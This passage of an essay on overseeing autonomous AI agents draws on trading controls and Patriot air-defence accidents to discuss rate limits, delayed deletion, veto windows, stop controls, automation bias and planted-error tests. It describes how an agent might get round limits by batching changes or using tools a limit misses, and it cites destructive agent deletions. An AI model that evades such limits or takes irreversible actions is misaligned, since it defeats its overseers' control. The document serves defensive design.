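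Defenders of halts reply that investors already had reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency. Prices near a threshold are usually falling fast anyway, so a rush of selling there doesn't prove that the threshold caused it. Research on daily price limits has found evidence for a magnet effect in Taiwan but not in Spain. China's two thresholds were also close together, which gave traders a reason to hurry after the first halt. The objection is much weaker against short halts, because a five-second pause traps nobody for long.

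An agent won't panic, but it could work around a limit. If it can detect that it has only two commands left this hour, it might pack more changes into each one, or look for a tool that the limit doesn't cover, much as orders for Accenture shares moved to other exchanges. The safest design counts effects, such as files deleted, whichever tool the agent uses.

### From orders to an agent's commands

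Hsu and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI agents at financial firms. In their most autonomous tier, nobody approves actions as they happen, and software blocks anything outside fixed bounds. Their example is card-fraud software, which approves or declines a payment within milliseconds but can act only within preset rules. Their controls include caps on transactions and their speed, a budget for each session, credentials that expire, and limits on how far a failure can spread between agents. Like the SEC, they let each institution set the numbers.

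Most trading controls have a counterpart for agents, but each one misses some kinds of mistake.

| Trading control | Limit for an agent | A mistake it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credit threshold | Total spending by all agents | Deleting data, which costs nothing to do |
| Maximum order size | Machines or records that one command may touch | A small target that happens to be vital |
| Rate limit | Deletions or restarts per minute | A single disastrous command |
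| Price band | Permitted range for a setting | A wrong value inside the range |
| List of securities a trader may not touch | Permissions that leave out whole systems | A harmful change inside a permitted system |
| Market-wide halt | Suspending every agent's permission to make changes | A command that has already run |

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is a good test of this list because it took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to respond. Knight's error did its harm through millions of orders, so almost any limit on the total would have interrupted it early. PocketOS's agent did its damage with a single command, which a spending limit or a cap of one deletion an hour would have allowed. Of these limits, only a narrower token would have stopped it.

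**Delayed deletion** would have helped even with the wrong token. When the agent asks to delete a volume, the software disconnects it and marks it for removal, but keeps the data. A separate program erases the data after a fixed period, using credentials that the agent doesn't have. Until then, anyone with the right authority can reconnect the volume. The agent must not be able to shorten the period or erase marked volumes early, since it might do so if told to free up space.

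Disconnecting the volume reveals mistakes while the data still exists, because a program that needs the data will fail within minutes. A volume used only for the annual accounts will produce no such warning, so the delay before deletion has to suit how often people need the data. Delayed deletion is unsuitable when the data needs to be deleted quickly, for example after a customer asks a company to erase personal information.

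The comparison with trading is weakest for measuring the size of an action. Brokers can express any order in dollars, add it to other orders and compare the total with a limit, but an agent's actions have no common unit. Counting deletions would rank deleting 10,000 temporary files above deleting one encryption key, even though the first may be harmless and the second could make every customer record unreadable.

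An organisation could give each action a dollar value based on the worst plausible loss, then cap the total. This would work fairly well for refunds or cloud spending. For a leaked document or an insulting email to a customer, the value would be a guess, and adding up guesses produces a total that looks more exact than it is. Separate limits for each kind of action are clumsier but avoid this false precision. The agent should have no access to the most dangerous targets, such as keys and backups.

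Stopping halfway is also riskier for an agent. A customer whose broker rejects the last 50 of 100 purchases still owns half the shares, but an agent that stops after moving half of a database may leave neither copy usable. The software should therefore check that the whole task fits within the limit before starting it, or be able to undo the finished part.

### Limits for the online shop

A limit needs to be high enough for normal work and low enough to contain a mistake until someone responds. The shop's agent restarts two web servers in an average hour. If failures come at random, more than two will occur in about one hour out of three, so a limit of two restarts an hour would often interrupt useful repairs. A limit of eight an hour would interrupt them only about twice a year.

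For the other side of the calculation, the shop can estimate the loss before a person responds:

loss ≈ r × h × w

Here r is the number of actions allowed per minute, h is the harm done by each wrong action, and w is the response time. Suppose a needless restart costs $100 in abandoned orders, an engineer may take 20 minutes to respond on a bad night, and the shop will accept a loss of $500 in that time. Then r can be at most 500 ÷ (100 × 20) = 0.25, or one restart every four minutes.

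Hourly limits miss mistakes that build up slowly. An agent that made seven needless restarts every hour would never reach the limit of eight, yet it would cost the shop $16,800 a day. Adding a limit of 75 restarts a day would cap the daily cost at $7,500. A normal day has 48 restarts, so the daily limit would rarely block necessary ones.

The agent may also start extra servers when the shop is busy, which costs money. These are the shop's limits, all of them invented:

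| Action | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Archive logs | 20 an hour | The agent stops archiving until the next hour |
| Restart a web server | One every four minutes, 8 an hour and 75 a day | The agent loses this permission until an engineer restores it |
| Delete an old storage volume | Approved identifiers only, one every ten minutes and ten a day, with the data kept for 30 days | The software refuses until the next daily list |
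| Switch the payment database | One automatic switch in 24 hours | The shop stays in its holding state and the software calls an engineer |
| Start extra servers | $50 an hour and $300 a day | The agent starts no more, and the software calls an engineer |
| Change its own permissions or limits | None | The software refuses and tells an engineer |
| All changes by all agents together | 30 an hour | Agents can read and report but not change anything |

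The ten-minute gap between deletions does the shop no harm, because deleting old volumes isn't urgent. If the first deletion breaks something, the engineer may find out before the second. Keeping the day's volumes for another 30 days costs $300 at the earlier price of $10 a day. If a wrong deletion would lose $400,000, and half of such mistakes are discovered in that time, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong deletion is above about one in 670.

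The limit of one database switch a day stops the software from switching back and forth between two copies that no longer match. The switch runs separately from the agent, so reaching the limit on all changes would not block the switch.

Some of these limits will stop the agent at a bad moment. If a faulty update crashes 15 web servers at once, the agent can restart only eight before it must wait for an engineer. The delay is a real drawback, but eight failures in an hour are a sign that restarting may not fix the problem. Knight's staff made their problem worse by repeating a change on seven servers that had been working correctly.

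Before a big sale, an engineer might raise the spending limit to $2,000 a day. The change should have an end date, after which the software automatically restores the old limit. Citigroup's threshold stayed at 15% for more than two years because resetting it depended on somebody remembering to review it.

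## Supervising with a right to veto or stop

Preset limits leave some mistakes for a person to catch. An agent limited to restarting eight web servers an hour can still restart the wrong eight, but an engineer who is watching could stop it after the first. The engineer may have only seconds to act, though. Air defence crews have supervised fast automated systems this way since the 1980s, and official reviews of their mistakes explain why the supervision failed.

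### Waiting for a yes, or acting unless someone says no

The Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has studied the system since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, an operator can also abort a missile already in the air.

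The first mode requires consent, as an approval gate does. The second gives the operator a veto, and the abort is a stop control.

| Supervisor's power | If the supervisor does nothing | What the supervisor has to do in time |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The action doesn't happen | Understand the proposal and approve it |
| Veto | The action happens | Notice the proposal, find a reason to doubt it and object |
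| Stop | The action continues | Notice that something is going wrong and halt it before the harm is done |

Suppose a system makes 100 proposals, five of them wrong, and the supervisor judges perfectly but looks at only 60 in time. If those 60 are typical, they include three of the wrong ones. Requiring consent would block all five wrong actions but also 38 right ones, while a veto would let all 95 right actions go ahead along with two wrong ones. The better choice depends on whether missing 38 right actions does more harm than taking two wrong ones. It probably doesn't for an agent that archives logs, but it could for an air-defense battery under attack, where each missed action could let a missile hit its target.

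Supervisors make mistakes, and a veto relies on their judgement more than the arithmetic suggests. An unsure person with ten seconds to decide will usually let the system proceed, because objecting requires a reason. Requiring consent is safer in that situation only if an unsure person withholds it. A supervisor who approves almost everything provides little more protection than one who has a veto and never uses it.

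### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight towards it. The object was a British Tornado descending to its base. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

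A minute is long enough for a quick check, but the battery's crew lacked most of the facts that would have helped. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second method of identification. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircraft's own crew did not know about.

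The software also defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, covering types from all over the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The British board of inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since its flight path was changing. But waiting might have killed the crew if the symbol had been right, and they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not concentrated on false alarms.

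In the Ministry's account, the crew decided to fire, so this was closer to mistakenly approving an action than to failing to veto one. Requiring the crew's approval added little protection when the screen, the training and the rules of engagement all made approval more likely.

Commanders then tried to add a second check before firing. According to Hawley, they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

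US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account of the order. In it, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, which made the operators "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles to be launched. Three groups of people thus took one another's error as confirmation, whereas in Hawley's account the director did not realise, or forgot under pressure, that the order would remove the last barrier to firing.

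An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight and doubted that the crew even knew they had fired on an aircraft. A stop control was available but of little use to people who thought the system was working correctly.

### Rare threats and frequent flights

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, points out that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days.

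Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, but those mistakes made up almost a fifth of the shots because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. A supervisor needs to know how often an alarm is false, and an overall accuracy figure that looks excellent in a test report doesn't show that. The shop could have the same problem if its agent checked the servers 41,000 times a month and reported nine real failures and two false ones.

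Training made the crews less likely to question an alarm. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports from an Army briefing that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. Hawley adds that after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot had seemed a great success, the Army cut training and put less experienced people in Patriot crews. A later inquiry criticised the remaining training for its "rote drills".

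Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode. He doubts that even better-trained crews could supervise such systems reliably, because it is hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens.

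After the second accident, the Air Force returned to strict consent, allowing Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for this, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board still judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot crews had engaged all nine threatening missiles and none caused damage. The board recommended more operator control, but Hawley accepts that crews facing many missiles at once would have to rely mostly on the software.

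### Experiments on following the machine

Soon after the Patriot accidents, the engineer Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot, published *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), the paper the FDA later relied on. Cummings argued that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in military command and air traffic control because the software is imperfect and conditions keep changing. Her advice is hard to follow in these settings because they also leave people the least time to decide.

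The paper draws on earlier experiments in aviation. In the best known, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students perform a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that was usually right, though they knew the gauges were more reliable. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When it wrongly prompted them to act, they did so 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

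These effects are large, and they are good evidence for automation bias. But the experiment compared people with and without an aid and did not vary how much time they had, so it provides no evidence that urgency increases the bias.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested people on a task closer to military work. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

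Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Those least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. For employers, the finding suggests that a short introduction to AI could make supervisors trust it more without making them better at judging its advice.

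However, participants did little better than chance at the task, identifying an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly in five practice rounds without a time limit, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer, so switching didn't necessarily indicate bias. Participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the deadline.

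In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, but this made little difference to the civilians.

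Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. Skill at the task is at least as plausible. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, so the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgement. If skill is the explanation, the shop should choose supervisors who could diagnose a failing server themselves, and worry less about whether they have taken a course on AI. It would still need a well-designed interface, since CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

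A supervisor can also be wrong to overrule the machine. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A veto would not have saved the airliner, because the crew who held it were mistaken.

### Software that takes over at the last moment

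In the Patriot's automatic mode, the software acts first and a person may intervene. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014, reverses these roles. The pilot flies, and the software intervenes only if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

The software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. The software does nothing until the path is about to touch the margin, then carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

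The designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They therefore aimed for the system to take over only when the pilot had about a second and a half or less to act. Taking over earlier would have interrupted pilots who were flying low on purpose and about to pull up anyway, and who would soon have switched the system off. The pilot can also override the system.

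Earlier systems only warned pilots, which does not help someone who has passed out. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover, but the software pulled the F-16 up before the student could. The Air Force and the manufacturer credit the system with saving more than ten pilots since 2014.

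Auto GCAS is an impressive precedent for software that acts without asking, but it has advantages that few agents share:

- Pilots practically never want to hit the ground, so the software doesn't have to guess what they intend.
- The ground stays where it is and doesn't try to deceive anyone.
- One manoeuvre works in nearly every case, and engineers could test it thoroughly in flight.
- An unnecessary takeover usually costs a few seconds of control, whereas an unnecessary Patriot launch can kill.

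A shop can create similar conditions for a few narrow hazards. For example, if its database needs two gigabytes of free disk space to shut down without damage, software could let the agent write files until only that much is left and then block further writes. Free space is easy to measure, nobody wants the database to run out of it, and the block is easy to reverse. The same method would not work for deciding whether an old storage volume still matters to somebody, because no measurement can settle that question.

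### Who sets the tempo

When an aircraft is falling or a missile is incoming, the people in danger did not choose the deadline. In other cases, the system's owners decide how fast it runs, and that decision determines how much time there is for review.

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines image recognition and other data to help the US military identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps used it to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. It helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

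A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. Many people can work in parallel, and planners may have examined some targets months before the war. If 100 reviewers each worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets, they would have an average of 72 minutes per target, while five reviewers would have less than four minutes. The total is evidence of a high tempo, but estimating review time also requires the number of reviewers, their hours and when each review began.

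Kahn and colleagues urge similar caution about Lavender, software the Israeli military used in Gaza to suggest targets. They think early reports that operators had only seconds per decision were probably wrong, and attribute the outcomes to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, giving operators more time would have changed little unless commanders had also required more confidence.

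One of the strikes on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek (November 2026) says that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Dario Amodei is reported as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

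These explanations call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer who spent an hour on the same file could still have approved the strike, and the remedy would be a new image of the site. If people ignored warnings, somebody needed the authority and the time to act on them. If reviewers relied too much on AI, a slower pace might have helped, although doctors in experiments made that mistake even when they had plenty of time. All three explanations are compatible with the claim that "a human makes the final decision".

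US policy does not specify how much review is required. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and Kahn and colleagues still cite it as national policy. The directive sets no minimum review time and does not require a person to approve every shot. It exempts some operator-supervised defensive weapons from its special senior-level review if they protect against time-critical attacks or attacks by many weapons at once. Because the directive concerns weapon systems, it offers much less guidance on software like Maven, which helps people choose targets but does not itself fire.

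Patriot operated under an older requirement for "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody ever defined this clearly, and that officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Officials could claim "appropriate" judgement just as easily unless somebody specifies what the person has to know and how long they have to find it out.

There is a serious argument for a fast tempo. While an analyst asks for another image, a mobile missile launcher may drive away, or fire and harm people whom an earlier strike could have protected. An army that strikes many targets at the start of a war may also prevent its enemy from retaliating. Rivals are making decisions faster, so a slow force might lose before it finishes its reviews.

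The opposing argument is that commanders often choose the tempo and then treat it as a fact of war. A building that has stood for years will usually still be there tomorrow, so if a plan calls for hitting it and hundreds of others within the hour, the plan creates the shortage of time. Kahn and colleagues cite scholars who fear that officers will become passive recipients of the software's output in these conditions. Their review would then be nominal, even if they formally approved every strike.

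Both arguments can be right about different targets on the same list. The sensible approach is to weigh the harm from delay against the value of a better review for each target, as the shop does for its database. A launcher that is about to fire may justify a decision in seconds, but it does not justify the same speed for a warehouse that is next in the queue. Surprise complicates this because it benefits the whole campaign and can make every target look urgent. But a planner who relies on surprise usually has time before the attack begins, and could use it to check the fixed targets again.

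Companies face a milder version of this choice. If an agent proposes 200 changes in one morning because a manager wanted the project finished that day, the manager set that pace and can slow it down.

### What experienced users of agents do

People who use coding agents have begun to move from approving actions in advance towards stopping the agent when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code before the company made automated checks the default. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next halt.

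Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may instead interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more correction. The Decoder concludes from the same figures that these users don't intervene much more often, and 91% of their turns did run without an interruption.

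Users also interrupted mostly for reasons other than danger. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone. An interruption rate therefore measures how actively people steer an agent, not what share of harmful actions they stop in time. Nobody planted harmful actions to measure that share.

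Users are unlikely to catch much by watching individual commands, because agents work too quickly. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In separate data, Anthropic found that each user prompt set off an average of around ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. Combining the two averages gives, very roughly, one action every four or five seconds. By the time a supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand a command had done so, the agent would have run about two more. Very long turns are also hard to supervise. By January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people can watch commands scroll by for that long without losing concentration.

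The agent also stopped itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. This is useful because it doesn't require a person to be watching closely. But an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and only 11% of its stops were to request approval or confirmation.

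Claude judged 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents from many of Anthropic's customers to be irreversible. That is roughly 8,000 actions, some of which may have been tests. Because the share is so low, an organisation could require consent for irreversible actions and let a person watch the rest with a right to stop them. People also seemed less involved in complex work. They had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones.

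Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action and should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with how few dangerous commands people caught when they had to approve each one. It is still unclear whether monitoring works better, because catching a mistake while the agent works may be just as hard.

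### What a supervisor must see

The Patriot director's order shows the danger of not knowing which mode a system is in. The most important line on a supervisor's screen is therefore the one showing what will happen if they do nothing, such as "Restarts server 12 in 40 seconds unless you object". That line should change visibly if the agent switches from asking for approval to acting without it, and no control meant for something else should cause that switch as a side effect.

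The screen should also show evidence that doesn't come from the agent. For the restart, it could show the error rate on server 12 as measured by ordinary monitoring software. Two agents that read the same faulty monitor don't provide independent evidence, and neither did the two Patriot batteries. A supervisor would learn more from one check of a different kind, such as whether customers are still completing orders through server 12.

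Supervisors can't follow every command, so software should pick out the changes that matter. A message such as "Has edited 14 files, all inside the project" takes two seconds to read. A message such as "Is about to use a login it has not used before" should also come with a sound. That alert might have given someone at PocketOS a reason to intervene. The sound should be rare enough that supervisors keep responding to it.

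A stop control has to work from wherever the supervisor is and without the agent's cooperation, as the deletion of Summer Yue's emails showed. It should also indicate what stopping will leave behind. An engineer may rightly hesitate to halt an agent halfway through moving a database. Two buttons could help, one that lets the agent finish its current step and one that stops it immediately, each with a short note on the state it leaves. As with a broker's kill switch, neither button can undo what the agent has already done.

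### When a veto window is worth having

A veto window delays every action, so it is worth having only when

p × s × d × L > c × W

This test adapts the earlier one for an approval gate but leaves out the losses from wrongful vetoes. The new quantities are s, the chance that the supervisor sees the announcement in time, and W, the length of the window in minutes.

Suppose the shop's agent can withdraw a faulty software update. A bad update costs the shop $50 a minute (c), one withdrawal in ten is a mistake (p), and each mistake costs $4,000 (L). A two-minute window costs $100 each time and gives the engineer a minute to notice the announcement and a minute to review it. With every necessary fact on the screen, the engineer might catch 40% of the mistakes they review (d). The window then prevents an average of $144 in losses if the engineer sees nine announcements in ten, but only $80 if they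 see half. It is worthwhile only if the engineer sees more than five announcements in eight.

Attention therefore matters most, and the shop can influence it. Software could open a veto window only when an engineer has confirmed in the last few minutes that they are watching. At other times, it would treat the action as unsupervised and either carry it out immediately within preset limits or leave it for someone to approve. The engineer should also have a "go ahead now" button to skip the rest of the window when the proposal is obviously right.

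The number of windows open at once also needs a limit. If 20 agents each announce six actions an hour, a new window opens every 30 seconds on average, and an engineer who needs a minute for each can review at most half. The shop could allow one open window per engineer and make the other agents wait.

A veto window is little use for three of the shop's original four actions. Archiving logs is too minor to be worth anyone's attention. Mistakenly restarting a single web server costs at most about $100, so even a short window would probably cost more than it saved. Deleting old volumes can wait for consent. For the fourth action, which involves the payment database, the ten-minute rule already works as a veto window.

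## Testing whether the oversight works

The online shop now has a form of oversight for each of its four actions, but much of the design rests on guesses. The shop has assumed that an engineer catches half of the wrong database switches in four minutes, that somebody will answer a call at 3 a.m., and that the stop control works. It can test all three assumptions without waiting for an accident.

### Planting wrong proposals

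The most direct way to test reviewers is to mix wrong proposals in with the real ones and count how many they catch. Hsu and colleagues call this habituation testing, and Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers used the same method. Each planted proposal has to be wrong in a way that matters, but software must block it even if the reviewer approves it.

At the shop, someone could take a volume that a server used yesterday and add it to the daily deletion list. The deletion program would keep a separate list of planted volumes' identifiers and block their deletion. The tester should first try that block on an empty volume.

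The planted volume should appear on the usual screen on an ordinary day, with the usual number of real requests and the usual deadline. Engineers should know that tests happen but not when. If the shop gave them ten suspicious volumes in a meeting room, it would learn only how well they find errors when they are looking for them. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, as long as the test doesn't harm their performance or the people the system affects. This rules out planting a false request during a real outage, so the shop should test the database switch on a copy of its systems.

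If the engineers catch all 30 planted deletions, the shop can be 95% confident only that their miss rate is below about 10%, as with the agent's clean rehearsals. Engineers who missed 10% of deletions would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). When nobody misses any of n planted errors, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Planted errors | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
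|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

These limits assume that the errors are about equally hard to spot. If the 30 errors are split evenly among three kinds, the limit for each kind is 26%. The engineers would need fewer successes to support a more modest claim. To show that the detection rate for database switches is above the assumed 0.5, they would have to catch at least 20 of 30.

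The shop reviews about 40 deletions a week, so planting two errors a week would take 15 weeks to reach 30. Planting more would be quicker, but engineers who keep finding errors look harder for them. Even two errors in 40 is far more than a good agent would make, so the measured detection rate is probably higher than the rate for real errors. Hsu and colleagues leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

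A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 30, so a second engineer should also recheck some of the real proposals that the first one rejected.

### Timing the whole chain

A reviewer who judges well may still start too late. When an agent hands a problem to a person, Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring the time to acknowledgment and the time to competent control separately, along with what the agent does in between. In a drill at the shop, an engineer might acknowledge the call after one minute, open the request after five, describe the fault correctly after 12 and decide after 13. If the shop tracked only acknowledgments, it would record a one-minute response, even though the engineer decided only a minute before the software would have switched the database anyway.

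The shop's plan to wait for a person is worthwhile only if somebody answers in time more than half the time. If the shop runs eight unannounced drills at night, it needs timely answers in at least seven to be 95% confident that the plan meets that threshold. Daytime drills are easier on everyone, but they are a poor test of how an engineer who has just woken up will respond.

Some drills should include two faults at once. The shop could make the payment database fail on the copy of its systems while 15 web servers are crashing. It could then check whether the database request reaches the top of the queue and whether two engineers work on the same fault. In another drill, the first engineer could deliberately ignore the call. The shop should also cut the network link that the failed systems use, to check whether the software that calls the engineers depends on it too.

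### Stop drills and gate tests

In a stop drill, the agent works on a harmless task, such as renaming test files, and somebody presses stop at a random moment. Testers then count every change made after the press, using the logs of the system the agent was changing rather than the agent's own account. If the agent acts every five seconds and takes 20 seconds to halt, it makes about four more changes, and ten such agents would make about 40.

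The preset limits determine whether four extra changes matter. The shop allows one deletion every ten minutes, so a 20-second delay would let through at most one deletion.

*Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight is especially difficult when several agents and their subagents interact. Some drills should therefore start after the agent has launched a subagent or scheduled a job for midnight. If the main agent halts but the midnight job still runs, the stop has failed. The supervisor should also try the stop control from a phone and check whether the halted task has left anything half finished.

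Approval gates need a similar test. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action. To tell which it has, the shop can reject a harmless request and check whether anything changed. It should then switch off the approval service and see whether the agent waits or carries on.

### How the records mislead

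Planted errors and drills take effort, so most organisations will also rely on logs between tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that do not rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes go up. Hsu and colleagues suggest tracking how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. A worrying pattern in any of these records can also have an innocent explanation.

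| Record | Possible warning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval latency | Reviewers answer faster than they could read | A request left open during a coffee break looks like a careful review |
| Edit rate | Reviewers never change a proposal | Some edits are cosmetic, and some proposals have nothing to edit |
| Rejection rate | Rejections fall over months | The agent may have improved |
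| Timeouts | Requests arrive when nobody is free | Reviewers can avoid timeouts by approving everything quickly |
| Overrides | Reviewers often act against the system | The count includes mistaken overrides |
| Requests for information | Reviewers ask nothing about high-stakes actions | The screen may already show the answer |

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to them. If the shop praised engineers for three-minute reviews, some would open a request and wait. Hsu and colleagues want protections for workers and safeguards against using the measures to punish them. Managers could reasonably see results for the team as a whole, while each engineer sees their own.

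### When approval is a formality

Hsu and colleagues use test results and logs to decide how much autonomy an agent really has. In their tier T2, a person approves every material action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. An agent belongs in T2 only if the evidence shows that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what it proposes. If they approve by reflex, the agent is in T3, even though its settings require approval.

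Data protection authorities reason similarly. The EDPS recommends treating a system as autonomous when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), cites European guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies the system's result without influencing it.

If the shop's engineers approve eight deletions in 40 seconds and miss most of the planted errors, the agent is effectively deleting volumes unsupervised. The shop's real safeguards are then the list of permitted identifiers and the 30 days for which it keeps the data. It should ask whether those would be enough if nobody reviewed the deletions.

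Deciding when approval has become reflexive is difficult. Hsu and colleagues set no threshold and say the link between such indicators and the tiers needs field testing. Planted errors are the better guide, because a reviewer who catches them is doing the job, even if they work quickly.

### Skills that fade

A team that passes its oversight tests may fail them months later. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation deprives operators of the practice they need to take over from it.

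Research has linked long use of automation to weaker skills, less critical thinking and lower vigilance. Developers have described becoming distant from the code they must review. In an early study of brain activity, people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity.

Much of this evidence is indirect. Writing an essay with a chatbot is very different from reviewing commands, and reduced connectivity during a task does not prove that a skill has been lost. Developers' own accounts are more relevant, but they cannot establish that developers catch fewer errors than before.

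One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an overseer has to follow an agent's plan as the agent carries it out. That is a good reason to think overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't settle whether people get worse at it over time.

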